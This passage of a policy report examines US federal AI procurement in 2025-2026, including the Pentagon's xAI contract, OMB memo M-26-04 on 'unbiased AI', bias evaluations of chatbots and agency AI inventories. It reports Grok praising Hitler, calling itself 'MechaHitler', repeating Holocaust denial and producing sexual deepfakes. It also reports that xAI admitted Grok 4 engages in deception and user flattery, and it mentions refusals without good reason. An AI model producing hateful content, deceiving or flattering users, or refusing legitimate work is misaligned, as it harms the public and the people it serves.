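On July 7, 2025, a week before the award, xAI updated its chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler in some responses, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler" and, by Warren's account, recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts. The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Awards $200M AI Contract to Musk’s xAI* reports that xAI deleted the posts, apologized and said it had corrected the system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before users type anything.

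If the prompt was the cause, a test of the underlying model in June might have found nothing wrong. To protect against this kind of failure, a buyer needs contract terms on updates, such as notice of changes to the prompt, tests before a new version goes live and the right to return to the old one. Even the Biden administration, in M-24-18, had only asked agencies to consider such terms. Khlaaf argued more broadly that a company able to steer its model's views with a few instructions has too much control over any military system that relies on the model.

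When Fortune asked about the award on July 14, a Pentagon representative said the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). xAI did not respond to Fortune.

Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on September 10. She asked him to answer by September 24:

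- whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was working for the government;
- whether it had gone through a review by DOGE, the cost-cutting office Musk had led;
- what xAI was to do, and how the department would use Grok; and
- who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure.

She also asked how xAI's contract differed from the other three. An answer might have shown whether CDAO had added any conditions because of the July posts.

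Warren suspected favoritism, since Musk had worked in the White House until May. The evidence for that is thin, and by June Musk and Trump were quarreling in public and Trump had threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Her point about data is stronger. She saw no sign that the contract limited how xAI could use the information it obtained. OMB's ban on training commercial models with agency data did not yet apply to new agreements, so only general law and whatever terms CDAO negotiated would have bound xAI.

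The department told DefenseScoop that it "responds directly to the author" of congressional letters. xAI did not comment. Warren's next letter suggests that she never got a full answer. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published it in March 2026, after the Pentagon had agreed to let Grok into classified systems. In it, she asked, among other things, whether the department had done any test and evaluation of Grok.

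That letter also cites Wall Street Journal reports that the National Security Agency had found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models, and that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated warnings about it before stepping down. Warren does not date the agency's review, so it is unclear whether CDAO could have seen the result before July 2025. Attack of the Fanboy quotes the department as responding that Grok "remains a competitive frontier model" and that "no media spin can change that", which does not address the security findings.

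### The companies' published safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's statement of which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. By July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had one in force. xAI had published a draft meant for future models in February but missed its own May deadline for a final version. It released Grok 4, its new flagship, on July 9 without a safety report.

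| Company | Framework at the time of its award | Safety results for its flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, revised April 2025 | Published with o3 in April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, revised May 2025 | Published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, revised February 2025 | Published for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after its first public release |
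| xAI | Draft only, final version in August 2025 | None for Grok 4 until August 2025 |

Two of the frameworks were already affecting products. In May, Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step three days after the July awards. DefenseScoop, citing The Verge, noted in September that xAI had not alluded to such protections. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, had said in July that the company did test Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside the company could examine the results.

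These documents are a limited guide to whether a product suits the Pentagon. The companies write the frameworks themselves and can change them at will, and the tests are mostly about misuse by the public. A model's good score on refusing to explain nerve agents is little help in predicting how often it will invent a detail in an intelligence summary. Still, CDAO could have read three companies' test results before signing. It would have had to ask xAI for results on its newest model, and it is not known whether it asked.

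### The case for and against a fourth supplier

Warren herself had made part of the case for more suppliers. In a May 2025 letter to Hegseth, she urged the Pentagon to encourage competition in AI and avoid consolidation, which could raise prices and concentrate risk (Reuters summary posted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). When the General Services Administration arranged its own deal for Grok that September, one of its officials similarly told Fortune (2025) that the agency liked "strong competition and market tension."

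Price probably mattered less to the Pentagon than being able to switch to another company's model if one fails, or if its developer withdraws it or refuses a particular use. Switching became a practical concern in February 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over permitted uses. Models from different developers may also make different mistakes, so analysts can compare their answers.

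A fourth supplier adds less benefit than a second, however, and the Pentagon would have had three without xAI. Each new supplier also gives the department another model to test and another company's security to rely on. Competition pushes suppliers to improve only what the buyer compares. If CDAO compared price and capability but not safety, adding xAI could have put the more careful companies at a disadvantage, since they spend time and money on tests that don't count in the selection.

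CDAO could have set safety conditions without excluding any company or reducing competition. It could have required xAI, as a condition of the agreement, to hand over its test results for Grok 4, explain the July failure and give notice of changes to the system prompt. The agreement may contain such terms. If it does, the department could easily have answered Warren's questions by saying so, but it has not done so publicly.

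### From prototypes to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon made its first department-wide deployment on December 9, 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for using commercial AI models in daily work. Google's Gemini was the only model available at first. In a memo, Hegseth told all staff to learn the platform and start using it in their work immediately. He wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

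The launch was hurried. A pop-up with a link appeared on staff computers, reading "I want YOU to use AI", and people in at least one Army office wondered whether they had been hacked. Hegseth's memo and videos on social media reassured them.

Adoption was fast. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reports 1.3 million users after five months. By the end of August 2026 there were 1.7 million, more than half of the department's military and civilian workforce. The department's figures do not include error rates or reported incidents.

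Later in December 2025, the department announced that Grok would join the platform in early 2026, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk’s xAI To Power Military AI Platform*. Senators objected in a February 2026 letter, citing Grok's record of denying the Holocaust and producing sexual deepfakes (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Grok did not join until August 31, 2026, the same day as a military version of ChatGPT.

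The department cleared both for Impact Level 5, a cloud security standard that allows sensitive but unclassified information. That clearance covers data protection, not whether a model's answers are accurate or whether the model is hard to manipulate. OpenAI's version keeps the department's data within its own environment and does not use it for training, which is one of the few contract-like protections made public.

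A safety argument for a platform like this is that an approved tool at least keeps the data on a system the department controls. Shanahan was sure in 2025 that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial chatbots against the rules, and NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that a defense security agency warned about such "shadow AI" in June 2026.

Most of the work on GenAI.mil is routine, such as logistics, contracting and human resources. Outside national security systems, M-25-21's safeguards apply to any office that uses Gemini as a principal basis for personnel decisions. But Hegseth told 3 million people to start using the platform "immediately", almost four months before the deadline for documenting those safeguards. The Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so outsiders cannot tell which offices use the platform for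 such decisions.

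## The AI Action Plan and the neutrality requirement, July to December 2025

On July 23, 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced its awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, the White House published a national strategy called the AI Action Plan. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. OMB turned the order into contract requirements in December with memo M-26-04. Under the memo, vendors must supply documents that help agencies check a model for bias, and some of these documents also describe the model's dangers.

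### What the Action Plan recommended on purchasing

The administration wrote the plan under Executive Order 14179, the January order that had also led to OMB's two April memos. Most of its 28 pages cover other subjects, such as data centers, energy and exports. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) note in *President Trump’s AI Action Plan* that the plan is not formally binding. Its recommendations therefore took effect only where a later order, memo or contract adopted them.

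According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration believed that slow adoption was holding back AI's benefits more than any shortage of good models. For federal agencies, it recommended

- an "AI procurement toolbox", managed by the GSA, from which any agency could easily choose among several models;
- a program for moving AI tools quickly from one agency to another;
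- access to frontier language models, with training, for all employees whose work could benefit; and
- pilot projects at agencies that run major public services.

With a shared toolbox, one agency largely decides the contract terms for the others. If the GSA negotiates a duty to report failures, every agency that buys through the toolbox can benefit, whereas a small agency is unlikely to get that term alone. The administration wanted the toolbox to comply with laws on privacy, data governance and transparency but did not mention safety testing in that recommendation. Elsewhere in the plan, it gave testing tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed in June.

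For the Pentagon, the administration recommended a list of priority tasks to automate. It also wanted agreements with cloud companies that would give the department priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

Two other recommendations were about the content of AI outputs. One was to update procurement guidelines so that the government would contract only with frontier developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The other was for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework*. That framework is voluntary, but agencies can make it a purchase condition, so NIST's edits can change vendors' obligations. In 2026, for example, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers that AI systems need to comply with the framework's guidance.

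The administration did not explain how it would identify an objective system. FedScoop's *Vetting of ideological bias in AI models* reported confusion about this at the time. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the law firm Skadden advised companies to consider how they might prove that their models qualified.

### Executive Order 14319

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by calling DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI outputs. It gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even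 to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of these examples involve images, but the order's mandatory terms cover only models that answer in natural language.

Trump accepts in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. As a buyer, he argues, it has a duty to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Agencies may therefore buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

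- *Truth-seeking.* A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality.* A model must be neutral and nonpartisan, and it must not "manipulate" its answers to promote "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

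The second principle clearly forbids a developer from instructing a model to favor a political party. It is less clear about a political lean that a model picks up from human-written training text without any decision by the developer. The ban on encoding judgments applies only to intentional acts, and "manipulate" also suggests intent. A test of a model's answers can reveal a lean but not whether the developer intended it.

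The exception for prompted judgments lets an official ask for a speech defending a new tariff. The exception for judgments that users can readily find out about is harder to interpret. Trump told OMB to let vendors meet this exception by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Read literally, the exception allows a developer to build in an ideological judgment and disclose it, but the order also requires the model to be "neutral" and "nonpartisan" and does not resolve the conflict.

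Trump also told OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid overly prescriptive requirements, let vendors take different approaches, and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems.

Under the order, each new contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles and include an unusual financial penalty. If the agency terminates the contract because the vendor breached it and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay "decommissioning costs". The order does not define these costs, but they might include moving records, disconnecting other software and retraining staff. For the department in the earlier examples, one hour of retraining for each of 40,000 employees, at $60 an hour, would cost $2.4 million.

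Such a bill could far exceed what the vendor earned. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). Merve Hickok works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that has pressed OMB for years to regulate agency AI. The xAI contract predates OMB's memo, so the penalty would apply only if the parties later added it to the contract.

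### How M-26-04 works

Vought signed the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on December 11, three weeks after the order's 120-day deadline. The memo repeats the order's two principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". The order still governs, but a vendor that reads only the memo will not see any ideology singled out.

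#### Which purchases it covers

M-26-04 covers any language model an agency buys, whatever the intended use, while the safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact uses. A chatbot that only tidies meeting notes therefore needs neutrality terms but no impact assessment. M-26-04 also requires agencies to ask about language models inside other software they buy, whereas M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them.

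OMB exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. Agencies do not have to apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source license, though they should check them against the principles before using them. Like M-25-22, the memo excludes AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. Agencies must consider whether to apply the requirements to models they develop themselves and to purchased AI that generates images or voices.

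#### The documents

An agency must get enough information from the vendor to decide whether the model complies with the principles. OMB defined a basic set of information, which agencies must request in every solicitation for a language model, and an enhanced set, which they may request if the planned use calls for it. A chatbot that answers questions from the public might justify the enhanced set. The last column of the table gives possible safety uses for the information, though safety was not OMB's stated purpose.

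| Document or information | Set | Possible use for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Basic | Shows which uses the developer considers inappropriate |
| Model, system or data card (a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model) | Basic | May report known risks, safeguards and test results |
| User guides and tutorials | Basic | Can warn staff about likely errors |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Basic | Can alert the vendor to other faults too |
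| Training steps that affect factual accuracy | Enhanced | Helps the agency judge the risk of invented facts |
| System prompts | Enhanced | May reveal instructions that cause harmful answers |
| Types of output that safety filters block | Enhanced | Shows what protection exists against misuse |
| Use of red-teaming against biased outputs | Enhanced | Shows whether the vendor tests its model under attack, but only for bias |
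| Training or development outside the US, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulations | Enhanced | Can reveal security risks in the supply chain |
| Bias tests, and benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy | Enhanced | Helps the agency compare error rates |
| Controls for the agency, such as extra instructions, filters and source citations | Enhanced | Lets the agency restrict or check outputs |
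| Changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model | Enhanced | Can reveal weakened or added safeguards |

System cards are probably the most useful of these for safety. Leading developers often use them to publish results from tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An agency can therefore receive such results through a rule about political bias. But the cards are usually public anyway, and OMB noted that vendors rarely produce all three types. OMB also did not say what the cards must contain, so a vendor whose card has no weapons tests can still satisfy the request.

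Hickok warns that vendors may treat the requirement as a "bureaucratic exercise" and give generic answers. Her example is xAI, which acknowledged deception, flattery of users and political bias in its belated model card for Grok 4 but gave no meaningful detail on how it was reducing them. The updated model card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

M-26-04 restores only part of what OMB removed in April 2025. Red-teaming records were once mandatory for general-purpose generative AI contracts. Agencies may now request them, but only for biased output. OMB also told agencies to keep additional requests focused on actions "directly relevant to the Principles". An agency can still ask to see tests for weapons knowledge, but it needs a reason other than the Principles.

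Requests for system prompts are more promising. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed the chatbot's system prompts, and an agency that had read them might have noticed the problem. However, a vendor could still change a prompt after the agency had reviewed it. In a footnote, OMB asked agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features to a model, but it did not require them to ask for notice of every new prompt.

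OMB also told agencies to avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. Agencies do not need the weights to ask a model political questions and compare its answers, and every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model. But some tests, such as examining a model's internals for behavior that ordinary questions do not trigger, require access to the weights or special help from the developer.

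#### New and existing contracts

The contract terms became mandatory for any solicitation or order issued after December 11, 2025. Orders include purchases under older umbrella contracts, so an agency could not avoid the terms by buying through those contracts.

OMB used weaker wording for existing contracts, saying that agencies *should* add the terms to the extent practicable, and at the latest before extending the contract. The department in the earlier example issued its chatbot solicitation in October 2025. If it signed a one-year contract in January 2026, the neutrality terms might not apply until January 2027.

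Hickok calls this "a massive loophole" because the government had already signed contracts with most of the leading developers. She wants agencies to review all these contracts immediately and suspend any vendor that does not comply. But an agency usually needs the vendor's consent to change a signed contract.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it. The executive order has no end date, so agencies would still have to buy compliant models after the memo expires, but without OMB's instructions on what to request.

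#### Reports and termination

By the March deadline, agencies also had to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Vendors had to provide a feedback channel too, which could be a general inbox. Hickok objects that complaints will usually reach only the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. This criticism applies more to members of the public than to federal staff, who should also have their agency's process. However, OMB did not require anyone to publish the reports or send them to OMB.

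Unlike the incident reports in M-24-18, these reports come from users, so the agency may never learn of a fault that only the vendor can detect.

Before terminating a contract, an agency should give the vendor a chance to correct the problem. OMB advised agencies to state in the contract that the document requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". This helps an agency terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Termination for default is worse for the vendor than termination for the government's convenience, because the vendor may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement and the termination will count against it in later bids. A knowingly false statement on a material point can also expose a company to triple damages under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. OMB did not repeat the rule on decommissioning costs, but the executive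 order still requires agencies to include it.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the guidance as relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information. That fairly describes what vendors must do at first, but the agency must then decide whether the model complies, and OMB provided no test or passing score for deciding.

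### From the memo to contract clauses

The Department of Energy sent instructions to its contracting officers in a letter dated May 8, almost two months after the March deadline. The letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), has a contract clause attached. The letter goes well beyond M-26-04 in some ways and is narrower in others.

It is narrower because it covers only purchases in which AI is a "predominant function" of what the department is buying and allows an exception for ordinary office software. It also leaves out management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run nearly all of the department's national laboratories. The department said the policy was difficult to apply to research and promised further guidance.

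For the contracts it does cover, the department set a stricter neutrality standard than the order's. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This wording applies regardless of the developer's intentions, so a lean picked up from training data could breach the contract. It also covers every "viewpoint", including false ones. A model that denies that vaccines cause autism disfavors a viewpoint, but the clause's other principle requires factual answers, so an official would have to find a sensible reading of the two together.

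The clause also contains several terms that bear on safety:

- The vendor must document known limitations and the ways in which the system fails.
- It must test periodically for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, and provide summaries on request.
- It must give advance written notice of material changes to the model, its training data, its safety policies or its content filters if they are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety.
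- On request, it must describe its red-teaming before deployment and its monitoring afterwards.
- It must have a process for handling reports of biased, harmful or false outputs.

The duty to test for demographic bias resembles one that OMB had dropped from its government-wide rules a year earlier. The department also did not limit the red-teaming request to political bias, so a contracting officer could use it to ask about weapons knowledge or cyberattacks. But the vendor only has to describe the tests it performed, not run a particular test or achieve a particular result. The notice-of-changes term is stronger than its equivalent in M-24-18, which agencies only had to consider, and it might cover another rewrite of Grok's prompts.

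If a vendor materially fails to comply, the department can send a written notice and set a period for corrections at the vendor's expense. It can then withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation, or terminate the contract. The clause does not address decommissioning costs, although the executive order requires a term on them in each new language model contract where the law allows.

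The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. In a memo, John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, told acquisition officials that they must comply with the White House's directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). He attached three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first to select which documents to request, and the other two contain standard language for solicitations and contracts. Buyers can adapt all three to the risk of a particular purchase, so two military services could ask the same developer for different things.

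By October 2026, the GSA had issued its own AI contract terms through a deviation from the procurement regulations, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

### Can a buyer measure neutrality?

People do not agree on what political neutrality is, so researchers have measured several different things. Their results for the same company's models vary widely.

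OpenAI published its own evaluation of political bias in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrasing the questions on each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model then graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. That estimate counts all answers, including recipes and code, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT is biased when people ask about politics.

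Anthropic's evaluation followed in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair took opposite political viewpoints, such as a request for an essay in favor of a policy and a request for one against it. One of Anthropic's own models judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic released the test so that others could repeat it.

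Both companies were grading products they sell and used their own models as judges, though Anthropic ranked two competitors ahead of its own models. Paired requests can also miss some bias, because a model may write equally good essays for both sides on demand but still take a side when someone asks it directly what the government should do.

In a Washington Post investigation, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested that kind of question. The Post based its test on 2025 research by Sean Westwood's lab at Dartmouth College and colleagues at Stanford, who had asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most models as left-leaning. The Post put similar questions to the models and classified the arguments in their answers as left-leaning or right-leaning.

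GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a summary of the test. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in 57 percent. Grok 4.3 produced more right-leaning answers than any other model but leaned left more often than right. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

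The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for both sides. The limit alone cannot explain the results, since Gemini usually included both. The small number of questions is a more serious weakness. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 商傳媒, puts the number at about 29 topics. Even if these were a random sample of political topics, Claude's 43 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The Post also reached the models through their developer interfaces, without personalization. A product sold to an agency may have a different system prompt and behave differently.

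OpenAI's models therefore look almost free of bias in the company's count of real answers, fairly even-handed in Anthropic's test, and strongly left-leaning in the Post's. The Post tested a newer model than the other two, but the different methods probably explain most of the difference in results.

An agency can do better by testing the model on the work it plans to use it for. If the department with 40,000 staff wants its chatbot to summarize public comments on proposed rules, it could create 100 sets of comments, each with ten in favor of a rule and ten against, of similar length and quality. It could then measure the share of each summary given to each side. If supporters get 60 percent of the space on average when the rule is liberal and 45 percent when it is conservative, the summaries lean left. The department could also swap the labels "Democratic" and "Republican" in the comments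 and see whether the summaries change. These tests would measure bias in the work the department is buying the chatbot for, though they would not establish that the model is neutral in general.

Someone still has to decide how much slant is acceptable and which questions have factual answers. A model that stated plainly who won the 2020 election would lose points on a test that rewards giving both sides, but the truth-seeking principle requires a plain answer. The truth-seeking and neutrality principles work together only if officials can agree on which questions are matters of fact and which are matters of opinion, and that is often what the political dispute is about.

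### Arguments over the requirement

Supporters of the requirement can point to the government's duty to serve people of every political view. A chatbot that explains benefits or drafts letters could introduce a slant into thousands of documents without anyone noticing. Applicants for federal benefits also cannot switch to a different chatbot, as they could at home. The Post's results suggest that some leading models have a political slant. Westwood told the Post that, on average, these tools do not represent nuanced policy debates neutrally.

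However, much government work has little political content. OMB noted that for a tool summarizing cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. A model that leans left on gun control may or may not treat benefit claimants unfairly. To find out, an agency would have to compare error rates between groups of claimants, which OMB stopped requiring in April 2025.

Companies object mainly to the vagueness. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, responded to the GSA's draft terms by arguing that language models produce probable answers and cannot guarantee accuracy. According to 商傳媒, it wanted the terms to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" from vendors. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticized the principles.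 Groups that oppose these companies on many other issues share their objection. The privacy group EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn called the principles "ill-defined" and asked the GSA to remove them, according to EPIC (2026).

The administration's best defense is that it kept the standard loose on purpose. Trump told OMB to avoid over-prescription and allow for technical limits, and vendors can meet much of the requirement with documents they already have. A precise rule might have forced every developer to train its models to pass a single government test. This defense is less convincing when a contract makes payment depend on compliance, as the Energy Department's does, because the vendor then bears the financial risk of a standard it cannot test itself against beforehand.

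The government could also influence what AI companies say to everyone else, because the cheapest way to keep a federal contract may be to change a model for all its users. The Action Plan would have increased this risk because its condition applied to developers and all their systems, while Trump's order applies to the models that agencies buy. That difference may matter in court. The government has wide freedom to choose its purchases, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not make groups adopt its views outside the program it was funding.

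A developer can also limit the effect by giving the government its own version of a model, with different instructions. Some evidence suggests that the pressure had little effect on chatbots. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not shifted significantly with politics in Washington. The researchers still warned that pressure on developers to please officials by making chatbots more conservative would undermine trust. Quizzes like these would miss smaller changes, such as a developer quietly weakening a filter against hateful content because an official might consider it ideological.

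The most serious objection is that an administration could use the test against companies it dislikes. Trump's order names only ideologies associated with the left, and the officials who judge compliance work for him. Hickok argues that enforcement has already been selective. A coalition that included her group gave OMB examples of Grok promoting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and repeating Holocaust denial talking points, and said buying Grok violated the order. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". According to Hickok, the administration had taken no action against Grok as of March 2026 and was expanding its use. Around the same time, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company, although his order to stop using its products came from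 a dispute over military uses and did not rely on the neutrality rule.

Contract law gives companies some protection. An agency that terminates a contract for default may have to defend its decision before a board of contract appeals or a federal court, where it would need evidence of a breach. Such evidence is hard to produce when the standards are this vague. But an agency needs much less justification to decline to renew a contract or to choose a competitor in the next round, and it can use either to favor or punish a company.

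## What agencies reported under both sets of rules, December 2024 to 2026

Most of the public evidence on whether agencies followed M-24-10 and M-25-21 comes from the inventories of AI uses they publish each year. Agencies write these themselves, and nobody outside routinely checks them. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so GenAI.mil does not appear. The inventories also count uses regardless of size, so a chatbot for a whole department may take up one line, just like a small pilot project.

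### The two inventories

The White House first released the 2024 inventory of federal AI uses in December 2024. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reports 1,757 uses at 37 agencies, including 227 that affected rights or safety. By January 23, 2025, late submissions had raised the total to 2,133 and the number affecting rights or safety to 351, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. The Department of Justice's 124 uses account for the whole increase in the number affecting rights or safety. Justice and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) together had 77 percent of the uses that needed safeguards, while five cabinet departments reported none.

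The table's 2024 figures on safeguards come from *AI in Action* (2025) by Martorana, the federal chief information officer at the time, who used the smaller December count. The 2025 figures on uses and missing information come from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the most thorough independent comparison.

| | 2024 inventory | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|
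| Total uses | 2,133 | About 3,600 |
| Uses that needed safeguards | 351 (16.5 percent) | 445 (12.3 percent) |
| Impact assessment | Completed for over 80 percent | No comparable total |
| Independent evaluation | Completed for over 70 percent | No comparable total |
| Appeal or opt-out | Nearly half of rights-impacting uses | No comparable total |
| Missing information | No comparable total | Over 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of it |

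Martorana gave no percentage for real-world testing. Brookings counted a use as incomplete if even one required answer was missing or "in process", so the last row does not show that agencies became less careful. The row may also omit corrections that agencies posted in April 2026.

Reported uses grew by 69 percent between the two inventories. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth at 105 percent because it starts from the outdated total of 1,757. Even the lower figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the growth is about 51 percent.

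NASA also accounts for about a third of the fall in the share of uses that needed safeguards, because it labeled only one of its uses high-impact. Without NASA in either year, the share falls from 16.6 to 13.9 percent.

The new definition may explain some of the rest, but the Biden definition already included the phrase "a principal basis", as Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* pointed out. Brookings contrasts a Trump test of whether AI is "the principal basis" for an outcome with a Biden test of whether it would "control or significantly influence" one. That looser Biden wording applied only to OMB's list of presumed uses.

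Brookings also tried to follow individual uses from one inventory to the next, matching them by agency and name because many entries have no permanent ID. Among the matched uses that had needed safeguards in 2024, agencies kept 175 (85 percent) in the new high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine that Justice used for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had not needed safeguards in 2024 became high-impact. About 144 of the 351 uses that had needed safeguards in 2024 had no match, perhaps because agencies had renamed or dropped them, and they may have fared differently.

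Officials also disagreed about what the phrase meant. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) excluded uses from the high-impact category if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) labeled uses high-impact while noting that their output was not the *sole* basis. Two Justice Department offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been linked to decisions on early release.

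### The deadline of December 1, 2024

OMB gave agencies extra time for 206 uses, according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page on the federal website CIO.gov. Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments.

The page lists the 206 extensions next to the early count of 227 uses, but the extensions cannot all be for those uses. That would leave only 21 uses without an extension, and DHS alone reported 24 that complied without one. If the extensions are for uses on the final list of 351, OMB extended the deadline for about 59 percent of that list. Martorana's statement that OMB granted extensions "in select cases" is misleading by either count.

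DHS published the fullest account of its decisions. *AI at DHS*, by its chief AI officer, Hysen (2024), reported 39 uses that affected rights or safety, 29 of them in operation. Of those in operation, 24 complied and five received extensions. Hysen granted no waivers. According to EPIC (2024), a coalition of more than 100 organizations had asked OMB before the deadline to refuse extensions for DHS systems that fundamentally failed the requirements.

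The five extensions went to a translation app, a body scanner, a tool that picks out faces in video evidence and two tools that search social media. Hysen wanted the extra time to get information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. M-24-18 was meant to help agencies get this information, but its terms for such contracts took effect only on the day of the deadline. DHS planned to stop using one of the social media tools, Fivecast ONYX, in 2025 for budget reasons.

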